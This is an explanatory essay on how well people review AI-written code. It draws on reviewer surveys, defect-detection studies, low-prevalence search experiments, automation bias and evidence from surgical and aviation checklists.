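Records of activity can't show how carefully anyone read. Newman and colleagues surveyed reviewers from 29 July to 21 August 2026, emailing 28,130 people who had recently commented on code at their company and using answers from about 9% of them. They also conducted interviews, mostly seeking out people with the heaviest review loads. The interviews therefore describe the strain where it is worst. The survey is a better guide to how common the strain is, although people with complaints may have been more eager to answer.

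Interviewees attributed the added burden to the number, size and poor quality of changes, to pressure to produce more, and to authors who did not look after their own work. They said that tired reviewers then read superficially or skip the review. He and colleagues inferred the same decline in attention, but their only evidence was missing comments.

Some of the burden comes from design decisions that teams used to make before anyone wrote code. Among respondents, 44% said that authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 56% and 15%, which the table lists for another question.) AI makes it easy to build a design and see whether it works, so the first serious discussion may happen in review, after the author has finished. One interviewee's team deliberately puts the design document and the code in the same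 pull request, and he asks authors to care more about the document.

Respondents also found review less valuable than before for learning new ways to code, by 50% to 28%. They said that authors now take comments less personally, by 31% to 12%, and some interviewees felt freer to raise small points because an agent often deals with them. This makes the rise in comments that Chen and Stratton measured harder to interpret. If comments take less effort to make and act on, reviewers will write more of them without necessarily reading more carefully.

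Developers said that AI tools improved the quality and speed of their reviewing. They used the tools to draft comments, understand unfamiliar changes and decide where to look first. But people who used AI for review were no less likely than others to have trouble keeping up. A survey taken at one moment can't establish that the tools fail to help. Developers with the longest queues have the most reason to try them, which would hide a real benefit. Still, the result fits what happened at He and colleagues' company, where AI reviewed most pull requests and the load on each human reviewer still doubled.

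Newman and colleagues then asked which remedies had helped. Respondents chose from among the strategies that they had used, so the researchers needed a way to combine partial rankings, and they used a Plackett–Luce model. It gives each strategy a positive worth, w. When a person compares the strategies in a set S, the chance of putting strategy i first is:

P(i first) = wᵢ / (sum of w over all strategies in S)

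A strategy with a worth of 3 would beat one with a worth of 1 three times out of four, whatever else is on the list. The model can therefore place two strategies on one scale even if few people have tried both, as long as other comparisons link them.

The strategies that ranked highest either improved the conditions for review or moved work away from the reviewer. An organisation might write down what experienced staff know so that AI tools can use it, or add a pre-review step. Newman and colleagues recommend requiring authors to work through an AI review before they submit. Interviewees also favoured directing human attention to the most important concerns. These findings are evidence of what reviewers find helpful. The survey did not count errors, and a strategy can make review more bearable without reducing the number of errors that reviewers miss.

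### Who still reads the code

The companies that build the models describe the same problem in their own teams. In April, Boonstra (2026) wrote in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* that in Google's Office of the CTO, where people and AI agents work together, the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code, writing tests and tidying up old code rarely slow her team down any more, but verification, code review and security do.

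Neither statement includes a measurement, and both companies sell AI tools. The statements are still some evidence, because a vendor has little to gain from saying its own engineers can't keep up. O'Reilly also cites data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, whose service automatically builds and tests code. Activity was very high on the branches where developers try out changes, but the amount reaching the main version was flat or falling.

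Some firms no longer require people to review code. StrongDM, a software company, tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", and Newman and colleagues list both it and OpenAI as companies that have built software "factories" run by agents with little or no human involvement. In a discussion of Meta, The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, quotes an unnamed insider who said that code changes with an additional AI review but no human input had become very common, and that a change that caused an outage appeared to be one of them. The insider also said that the team that would normally have watched for security breaches was in disarray, so if the account is accurate, the lack of human review was not the only weakness.

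Public projects have less room to add reviewers because many depend on volunteers. Guidelines from Debian, which maintains a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security foundation, take the opposite approach from StrongDM and require human review of every pull request. Newman and colleagues report that both cite security and the need for a person to take responsibility. But requiring review doesn't give projects the reviewer time to carry it out. Research that He and colleagues summarise suggests that AI-assisted output leaves maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

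AI also reviews code on public platforms. According to *Agentic Code Review*, GitHub has said that its Copilot tool has carried out more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that more than one in five reviews on the site involves an agent. The count does not measure whether a person also read the change or acted on what the tool found.

Earlier studies, as He and colleagues summarise them, found that agent-written pull requests merge faster than others but that projects accept fewer of them. At the company with the output target, AI-labelled changes took longer. The difference may arise because most of the agent-written pull requests that Raida and Hou examined on GitHub were each handled by a single developer, who didn't have to wait for a reviewer. A quick merge may therefore reflect the absence of a second reader rather than the quality of the code.

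### Limiting what comes in

A project can also refuse work before it reaches a reviewer. Pi, an open-source software (OSS) project, automatically closes pull requests from anyone not already trusted and sometimes takes "OSS vacations". *The Final Bottleneck* cites Pi as an example of limiting incoming work when one part of a process suddenly becomes much faster.

This resembles the policy of holding back whatever nobody has reviewed, except that authors know before they do the work whether it will be reviewed. Suppose that trusted authors wrote 200 of the invented team's 480 weekly changes. The team could review those 200 carefully and turn the other 280 away, and four serious errors would escape, the same as under the holding policy. If trusted authors also made mistakes in only 3% of changes instead of 5%, 2.4 would escape. The gain comes from knowing something about the author, which takes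 much less effort to check than a change does.

A project that closes strangers' pull requests unread loses the good work among them. At an error rate of 5%, 266 of the 280 rejected changes would have contained no serious error, though some of them might have been useless for other reasons. Newcomers also can't earn trust through good pull requests, so the project has to offer them another way in or depend on the same few people until they leave. A company can't turn away its own staff like this, but it can ask them to submit less. Woodruff proposes a "Half Rule", under which authors generate half as much, keep each change below a set size and review their own generated code first.

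By contrast, the target at He and colleagues' company rewarded every additional merge and set no goal for review. He and colleagues advise firms that adopt such targets to also set targets for the coverage and depth of review, decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review, and track the code that people no longer read. One firm in Chen and Stratton's interviews now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code, a rule it adopted only after AI-written changes had caused outages.

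## How many errors a reviewer finds, and what lowers the number

Requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-written code stops an error only if the engineer notices it. The chance that the engineer does is the detection rate, d. It is hard to measure in everyday work because nobody knows how many errors there were to find, so researchers plant errors themselves or wait to see which ones turn up later.

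### What careful reviewers find

For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors of method to each of three test papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. The researchers also randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Training made little difference, and the averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. In a 1998 experiment, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper, and no reviewer found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

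A reviewer can reject a bad paper after finding only some of its errors. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 95%. But if an AI-written change contains a single serious error, the chance of catching it at the same rate is only 29%. The lower rate also matters when the author will correct only the errors the reviewer lists, because on average about six of the nine will remain.

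Programmers do better, at least when reviewing their own work. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers review their own designs and code. At the recommended reading speed of 200 lines an hour or less, reviews caught nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from courses in the same method, puts the share of design defects caught at 53%.

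Reviewers of AI output probably find a smaller share of errors than these rates suggest. The developers already understood the code they were reading, whereas someone reviewing AI-written code often has to work out what it is for. The percentages also leave out any defects that nobody ever found, because the defects were not planted.

The 60% detection rate assumed for the invented team is generous, since it is near the top of the range for code and about twice the rate for medical papers. At 30%, the team's 200 careful reviews would catch only three of the 24 serious errors each week.

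### Reading speed

Kemerer and Paulk found that reading speed affected the share of defects removed even after they allowed for the developer's ability. A likely reason is that many faults lie in how one line relates to another, perhaps in a different file. A reader who moves on before working out what a line does can still spot a misspelt name, but not a wrong assumption. Part of the relationship could also come from defects slowing the reader, because writing up a defect takes time and clean code is quick to read.

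AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a study in which reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they had more than 200 lines to review. Conley, in a blog post that appears to discuss the same study, adds that reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Neither result shows what share of the defects reviewers found, and a large change may contain fewer defects per line to begin with, for example if it renames one function in a hundred places.

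Suppose the invented team's average change is 100 lines long. A careful half-hour review then covers 200 lines an hour, the slow speed at which Kemerer and Paulk's developers did well. Skimming the same change in 12.5 minutes covers 480 lines an hour, faster than the speed at which Conley reports mostly poor results. This makes skimming look worse, but it doesn't show whether skimmers would find more or less than the 25% of errors needed to break even.

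The size of changes matters too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request reached 61 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about 18 minutes to read that many lines and three hours to read a 600-line change.

### Time on task

Three hours is also a long time to concentrate. Psychologists study sustained concentration with vigilance tasks, in which people monitor a display for a signal that rarely appears. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) explain in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that attention fluctuates, and a signal can appear and disappear during a lapse.

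Code and reports stay on the screen, so a reviewer whose mind has wandered can go back. But she may not notice that it wandered, and count the page as read. Based on the code review study, Conley advises reviewers to stop after an hour at most. That is a sensible precaution, but the study used records of ordinary work, in which the longest reviews may also be the hardest.

Tiredness is also unlikely to be the main cause of missed errors. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, six radiologists read 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours. They missed far fewer cancers than they and their colleagues had in normal work, where the same cases came a few at a time.

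### Rare errors

The main difference between the two settings was how often cancer appeared. The idea that rarity itself causes misses came from the laboratory. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects, in cluttered images made to resemble X-rays. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were also much quicker to declare an image empty. (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later account of the experiment, gives the lower figure as 2%.)

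Evans and colleagues then tested specialists at work. They chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, and over nine months slipped them into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Each case went to one radiologist, and none of them reported noticing that a case didn't belong. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in the laboratory:

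| | In the clinic | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. The two settings differed in how rare cancers were, but the radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases were a test. If that knowledge affected their effort, though, they should have tried harder in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

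Signal detection theory separates two explanations for a miss. Observers may be less able to tell a target from its surroundings, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or they may see the same thing but demand more evidence before they report it, which is a higher threshold. With the detection rate as H and the false alarm rate as F:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the clinic, H was 70% and F was 20%, giving a sensitivity of 1.37 and a threshold of 0.16. In the laboratory, H was 88% and F was 27%, giving a sensitivity of 1.79 and a threshold of −0.28.

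By this calculation, the radiologists were both worse at distinguishing cancer and more reluctant to report it in the clinic. If the reporting threshold alone had changed, they would have missed 17% of cancers, not 30%, at a false alarm rate of 20%. The calculation is rough because it pools different readers and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

The wider literature attributes the effect mainly to the threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were higher by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The true effect may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts, which can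 happen when journals prefer striking results. Usable data were also available for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A reviewer with a high threshold has noticed something odd and let it go, so asking her to report weaker suspicions would recover some of the missed errors but also produce more false alarms. It would not help a reviewer who stopped looking too soon. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading model that allows for both explanations, with one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search.

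The effect also seems to depend on how rare each kind of target is. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The researcher Stephen Mitroff points out that in mammography, any one sign of cancer is much rarer than cancer as a whole. The same is true of code. If 5% of changes contain a serious error, the share with a leaked password or a race condition (a fault that depends on the order in which two processes run) may be a small fraction of 1%.

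### Automation bias

A reviewer who has seen a tool get things right many times has a reason to check it less. In AI-assisted review, automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept code because a capable model wrote it, or to rely on an AI tool that has already looked for faults.

The second route can cancel out the benefit of a good tool. Suppose that a tool flags half of all serious errors and the reviewer acts on every flag. If she still finds 60% of the remaining errors herself, the two together catch 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. If she relaxes and finds only 20% of the rest, they catch 60%, exactly what she would have caught alone. Any further relaxation makes the pair worse than the unaided reviewer. (All these rates are assumptions, and the errors that a tool misses may also be harder for a person to find.)

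Developers say that they distrust AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI. Each answered the same questions about changes written by people and by AI:

| | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
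| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Own reasoning through critical cases is what most often settles approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change stayed uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Respondents were also less likely to treat test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes, and 61.1% said they required more evidence overall. Some of this caution shows in behaviour at the company that He and colleagues studied, where AI-labelled changes took longer in review. However, a falling share of all changes there reached a human reviewer. Rahman and colleagues also cite studies of public code which found that many agent-written pull requests get no human review. An organisation can therefore check less overall even when its reviewers are strict with the AI-written changes they read.

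Experiments with authorship labels give mixed results. According to a summary by Rahman and colleagues, Huang and colleagues had 37 students review code changes attributed to a man, a woman or a machine, and the students accepted slightly fewer of those attributed to the machine. In a study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students repairing code checked some things more thoroughly, and performed better in some respects, when they knew a language model had written it.

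In the largest of these experiments, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision, varying the complexity of the code and whether the label named a person or an AI. The label made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. This fits a broader complaint from developers in Rahman and colleagues' survey that plausible code was hard to validate without reliable knowledge of the surrounding project. Telling reviewers that AI wrote a change may therefore help less than making the change easier to understand.

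People may be less wary of AI while they are writing with it. Perry and colleagues gave some of their 47 participants an AI assistant for security-related programming tasks. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, according to Rahman and colleagues. An overconfident programmer is a poor first check on AI-written code, and may pass her confidence on to the reviewer when she describes the change.

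None of these four experiments tested what happens when an AI reviewer falsely reassures a human reviewer, for example by reporting that a faulty change is clean. They therefore do not show how much less thoroughly the human would search, which determines whether the tool in the example helps. Many respondents to the survey by Newman and colleagues worried that they had become less thorough in this way, but their worry is not a measurement of the effect.

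### Approving by habit

Many AI coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request calls for a very small review, and nearly all the requests are harmless. Much as in the search experiments, the target is rare and one answer is almost always right, but here the user also wants the agent to get on with the job.

A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a user who judges every request perfectly will approve 99.9% of them, while one who approves everything without looking will approve 100%. To tell them apart, we need to know what each does with the harmful requests. An agent that makes 100 requests a day would make a harmful one about every ten working days, so the inattentive user could go for weeks with no sign that anything was wrong.

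Repetition can also make a reviewer's response automatic. Caruso and colleagues list strongly prepared motor responses among the influences on how many rare targets people miss, and they cite an experiment in which making people wait before answering reduced the bias. That suggests asking for permission less often and making the user pause when approving a request could do real damage. A pause on every request would mostly add delay and give users a good reason to switch the requests off.

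Approving pull requests without comment may become a habit in the same way. A reviewer who has approved 50 sound changes in a row has learned that approval is usually right, and approving the 51st is easier than reading it.

### When the model gets better

Better AI models should make rarer and subtler errors, and both changes make a reviewer's job harder. Suppose that for the invented team the share of faulty changes falls from 5% to 1% while the detection rate falls from 60% to 40%, and that reviewers still pick 200 of the 480 weekly changes at random:

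| Per week | Now | Fewer errors, same detection | Fewer errors, lower detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of changes with a serious error (p) | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Changes with a serious error | 24 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Errors escaped | 18 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Review hours per error caught | 17 | 83 | 125 |

At the same volume, the team is much better off with a model that makes a fifth as many errors. Escaped errors fall from 18 a week to 4, and the lower detection rate accounts for only 0.4 of those 4. Even if the reviewers found nothing, 4.8 errors a week would escape, still far fewer than 18.

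The team can no longer tell how many errors it has. Its reviewers find none in 45% of weeks, compared with about one week in 400 now. If the manager assumes that they still catch 60% of the errors in what they read, the 0.8 errors they find each week imply that 0.67% of changes are faulty and that 2.4 errors escape. The true figures are 1% and 4, so the manager underestimates the escaped errors by 40%. Because the low estimate looks like good news, the manager might naturally cut review hours, raise the number of changes or give the model riskier work, and any of these could increase the harm.

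All the rates in the table are assumptions. Researchers have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but nearly all of that evidence compares about 50% with a few per cent or less, so it provides little information about going from 5% to 1%. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in threshold grew by 0.054 of a standard deviation for each percentage point of difference in target frequency. If that trend continued, going from 5% to 1% would add only about 0.2, compared with the average shift of 1.8, so most of the effect would already be present at 5%.

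In the screening game, detection collapsed for items with a prevalence below 0.15%, which suggests that reviewers' detection rate can fall steeply as errors become very rare. Which result is the better guide depends on whether reviewers respond to how often they find any serious error or to how often they find each kind. The detection rate could drop from 60% to 40%, but rarity alone may not cause that. The errors would probably also have to be subtler or the reviewers more trusting.

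### Do image searches predict how people read code?

Searching an X-ray for a tool differs from reading code or a report. The volunteers knew what a tool looked like and didn't need to know why the image existed. Code reviewers often have to infer what a program should do before they can spot an error. They may therefore miss many errors because they don't understand the code, however common the errors are. The BMJ reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors even though every test paper had nine of them.

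The field evidence answers part of this objection. Evans and colleagues tested experienced radiologists during their normal work, on images that take years of training to interpret. Specialists who screen cervical smears show a similar effect, and *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found one in airport screeners soon after their training. Expertise and real stakes do not remove the effect. But all three groups search images for a known class of target, so the objection still applies to reading.

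Feedback may matter more than the difference between images and text. In many laboratory tasks, people learn after each trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was no target, which teaches people to expect none. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in threshold in studies with this feedback, and they warn that such studies may overstate the problem for workplaces without it. Code reviewers seldom get immediate feedback and may hear of a missed error months later or never.

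Without feedback, people sometimes show the reverse bias. When sorting items into categories, they start to count milder cases as targets as clear ones become rare, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. In code review, this might mean that reviewers comment more on small matters as serious faults disappear, so a rise in comments would not show that they were catching more serious faults. In search tasks, however, removing feedback has mostly weakened or eliminated the usual bias without reversing it.

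Field data on code can't yet show whether reviewers miss more faults when faults are rare. The data available to He and colleagues covered comments, delays and reverts, but not the faults that reviewers missed. Kemerer and Paulk had defect counts, but their developers were reviewing their own work and the study was about speed. A direct test would put the same faulty changes in queues where errors were common and queues where they were rare, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Until someone runs that test, a team that wants to know its detection rate would have to measure it, for instance by slipping known errors into the queue.

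## Checklists for carrying out a procedure: surgery, intensive care and aviation

Reviewers miss many errors, so it helps if authors make fewer. A procedure checklist is meant to prevent errors by prompting people as they work. Most of the evidence on these checklists comes from operating theatres, hospital wards and cockpits.

### How a procedure checklist works

The best-known example is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. The surgical team goes through its 19 items in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Everyone present already knows that the patient should get antibiotics on time and that the surgeon should operate on the correct side, but the team uses the list in case somebody forgets.

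*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety* (de Jager, McKenna and colleagues, 2016) reviews 25 studies of the WHO checklist and separates its direct effects from its indirect ones. One direct effect is preventing infections by having antibiotics given on time. The checklist may also indirectly change how the team works together, which matters because most surgical errors come from failures of communication, leadership and teamwork. An item that needs a spoken answer gets people talking, and a pause gives a nurse who has noticed a problem a natural moment to mention it.

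Some hospitals also authorise junior staff to stop the work if a senior colleague skips a step, but that permission may not be enough. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes crews on 60 ordinary flights, observed by one of the two researchers, an airline pilot. When the first officer was flying, captains pointed out 27.9% of the first officer's departures from procedure. First officers pointed out only 12.1% of the captain's departures when the captain was flying. The researchers could not tell whether first officers noticed less or kept quiet more often.

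### "Read, then do" and "do, then confirm"

*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes two main ways airlines use checklists, the "do-list" and "challenge-response". With a do-list, or "read, then do", one pilot reads out an item, and the other carries it out and announces the result before they move on to the next. With challenge-response, or "do, then confirm", the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. Then one reads out the critical items, both look at each control, and the other pilot states its setting. Most airlines preferred the second method or a mixture of the two.

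"Do, then confirm" gives the crew two chances to get each item right. If a pilot forgets an item with probability m, and the later check misses a forgotten item with probability u, then:

chance that the item stays wrong = m × u

If m is 1% and u is 10%, an item stays wrong once in 1,000 flights instead of once in 100. A crew that skips the first stage and sets the controls while reading the list loses one of its two chances to get an item right. It may also miss some steps, because a confirming list usually covers only the critical ones.

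The multiplication assumes that the two lapses are independent, but an interruption can cause both. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit without extending the flaps, and the aircraft crashed. Pilots at the airline normally ran the taxi checklist a minute or two after the aircraft began to move. On this flight, the crew had to deal with new weather information and check the runway data, and by the time they finished, the aircraft had passed the places that usually reminded pilots to start the list.

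It is tempting to make a list safer by adding items. Degani and Wiener compared two airlines flying the same type of aircraft, the Boeing 757, and found that one required 50 checks before take-off and the other 13. A longer list covers more, but it also gives the crew more opportunities to skip something. If each item has a chance q of being missed, independently of the others, a list of n items has at least one omission with probability:

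1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants, where operators omit about one item in 100 from a list they can't mark and three in 1,000 from a list on which they tick off each item. At those rates:

| | 13 items | 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an omission, no marking | 12% | 39% |
| Chance of an omission, with marking | 4% | 14% |

Long lists also encourage shortcuts. At another airline, the lists for starting, taxiing and taking off had 81 items, and its pilots worried about poor discipline on short routes, where crews can run the same lists up to ten times a day. Some pilots check only what they call the "killer items". Managers still have a reason to add items, because doing so shows regulators that the company has responded to an incident. Degani and Wiener warn that the checklist then becomes a "dumping site" and pilots take it less seriously.

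### Ticking without checking

Dismukes and Berman recorded even the smallest departures from the airlines' written procedures. Of these, 194 concerned checklists, or about three per flight:

| What the crew did | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Ran a "do, then confirm" list as "read, then do" | 48 |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 |
| Left out an item, or answered or finished the list incompletely | 42 |
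| Started the list at the wrong time | 31 |
| Recited the list from memory | 17 |
| Did not call for the list | 13 |

Someone corrected only 28 of the 194 checklist errors (14%). When a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, the other pilot usually noticed, and the crew corrected 10 of the 13 cases. But crews corrected only one of the 48 cases in which they had merged the two stages into one. A missing checklist is easy to notice, but a badly run one sounds much like a well-run one. Similarly, an approval without comment doesn't show how carefully the reviewer checked the work.

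Pilots can fail to check an item without realizing it. Many pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had at some point looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as correct and answered accordingly. After a Delta Air Lines crew took off from Dallas-Fort Worth without extending the flaps, investigators heard on the cockpit recording that the expected answer to the flaps item had come less than a second after the question. NASA researchers who tracked pilots' eyes also found that pilots sometimes look at an instrument and see what they expect to see, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

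Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer checklist items with the value on the instrument wherever possible, such as "30.10" rather than "checked" for "altimeters". A pilot can say "checked" without looking, but a number that changes from flight to flight is harder to give by habit. A pilot can still recite a number that is usually the same.

These lapses were a small fraction of what the crews did. One airline's lists contained 197 challenges and responses, so three lapses per flight would be about 1.6% of them. Since a pilot can go wrong on each item in several ways, Dismukes and Berman put the rate per opportunity for error at well under 1%. The lists also helped crews catch mistakes. One captain forgot to tune his navigation radio for the landing, and the crew noticed when they reached that item on the approach checklist.

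The crews knew that a researcher was sitting behind them, so their everyday habits may be worse than what he observed. On the other hand, he used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at an item, which is an imperfect method.

Most lapses do no harm because something else is only occasionally wrong at the same time. In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus failed to notice that a pressurisation switch was in the wrong position, first during preflight preparations and then on two checklists. The pilots lost consciousness and all 121 people on board died. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew had forgotten a critical task and then failed to catch the omission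 with the checklist. These five accidents do not give a failure rate for checklists, because nobody can count the accidents that checklists prevented.

### Surgical patients before and after

Of four studies of the WHO surgical checklist, the first three had progressively stronger designs, and the fourth was less rigorous than the third. Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist came into use with 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Urbach and colleagues (2014) made the same comparison across Ontario, with more than 100,000 operations in each period.

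Haugen and colleagues (2015) ran a stepped-wedge trial in Norway, in which every surgical unit eventually adopts the checklist, but in random order. Researchers can then compare units that have started with units still waiting, to separate the checklist's effect from improvements that were happening anyway. Haynes and colleagues (2017) compared 14 South Carolina hospitals that had completed a voluntary checklist programme with the state's other hospitals, from 2010 to 2013.

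| Study | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Haynes, eight countries | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach, Ontario | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen, Norway | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |
| South Carolina, programme hospitals | 3.38% to 2.84% | not compared here |
| South Carolina, other hospitals | 3.50% to 3.71% | not compared here |

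The checklist became famous because deaths fell by nearly half in the 2009 study, but the counts were small, with about 56 deaths before and 32 after. De Jager and colleagues report that deaths fell significantly only at the hospitals in Jordan and the Philippines, in both cases to zero. Wound infections fell by far the most at the Philippine hospital, from 20.5% of patients to 3.6%. Complications also fell significantly in England, while the other five hospitals had no significant changes. The hospitals averaged fewer than 1,000 patients each, so the study could easily have missed a real effect at one of those five.

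Many people read the Ontario study as proof that the checklist doesn't work. But a rough calculation from its figures, treating each operation as independent, gives a range from an 18% fall in deaths to a 1% rise. Ontario therefore rules out anything close to the 47% fall in the 2009 study, though a fall of 10% would still be compatible with the data. (De Jager and colleagues give the difference in deaths a p-value of 0.07. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, give 0.13. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05.)

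The Norwegian trial is better evidence that the list can reduce complications, because units started using it in random order. Infections, bleeding, and heart and breathing complications all fell. The trial was too small to settle whether deaths fell, and staff received lectures and other teaching along with the list. The South Carolina result is encouraging, but it comes from hospitals that chose to join the programme and finished it, and such hospitals may have been improving for other reasons.

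### Why the surgical results differ

Patients in Ontario were already much less likely to die than those in the 2009 study, so there were fewer deaths for the list to prevent. De Jager and colleagues found a significant fall in deaths in three quarters of the studies from developing countries and, by their count, in none from developed ones. In a randomised trial in India, 10% of patients died without the list and 5.7% with it. However, De Jager and colleagues' table includes a Dutch study in which the odds of death were 15% lower after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so the difference between rich and poor countries is less clear than their count suggests.

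Training is another difference, and researchers have seldom separated its effect from that of the checklist. Qaiser and colleagues report the results of one American team that did. Complications affected 23.6% of earlier patients, 15.9% of patients whose surgical team had only received training, and 8.2% of those whose team had also used a checklist. Half of the improvement came with training alone. The last group had only 73 patients, six of whom had complications, so a few more complications would have changed its rate noticeably.

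Adopting a checklist does not mean that people use it properly. In a British study, 11.2% of patients had complications when the team completed the checklist, compared with 16.9% when it did not. Completing the list may protect patients, or teams may complete it when an operation is going smoothly and abandon it in an emergency. Comparisons between hospitals have a similar weakness, because hospitals that use checklists reliably may also do many other things well.

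Surgery has also been getting safer, so the gain measured in a before-and-after study includes any other improvements made over the same period. After Auckland City Hospital introduced the checklist in 2007, patients spent an average of one more day alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery. But outcomes there had been improving since 2004.

A study with a comparison group can even find the opposite result. In one British study, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% after staff received teamwork training and began using the checklist, but fell from 27.1% to 25.7% among patients treated over the same period without the training or the checklist. Only four of the 25 studies that de Jager and colleagues reviewed had such a comparison group.

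Combining many weak studies does not make the evidence strong. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The estimated reductions were 23% to 25% for deaths, whether measured as risk or odds, and 27% to 44% for complications. He rated confidence in all three as "critically low", the lowest grade on a standard tool for assessing reviews. Most of the underlying studies were observational, and the reviewers had not adequately accounted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish favourable results.

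A low rating means that the pooled figures are unreliable and the true effect could be smaller or larger. Counting favourable studies is no better, because it gives the tiny, non-significant fall in deaths in Ontario the same weight as the near-halving in the 2009 study. Qaiser and colleagues report that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies and conclude that the checklist improves outcomes. De Jager and colleagues counted only significant changes and reached a more cautious result, with complications falling in 10 of 20 studies and deaths in 4 of 18.

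It seems most plausible that the surgical checklist has a modest benefit, which is larger where teams had often missed basic steps. The trial in Norway is evidence that the checklist does some good, but the results from Ontario suggest that simply introducing it is unlikely to reduce deaths dramatically.

### Infections, childbirth and intensive care

Checklists had their most striking success in intensive care, where patients often have a catheter, a thin tube, in a large vein. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a programme in 103 intensive-care units, mostly in Michigan. Doctors inserting a catheter had to follow a few known steps, such as washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine. A colleague used a checklist to confirm each step and could stop a doctor who skipped one, except in an emergency. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4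 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months.

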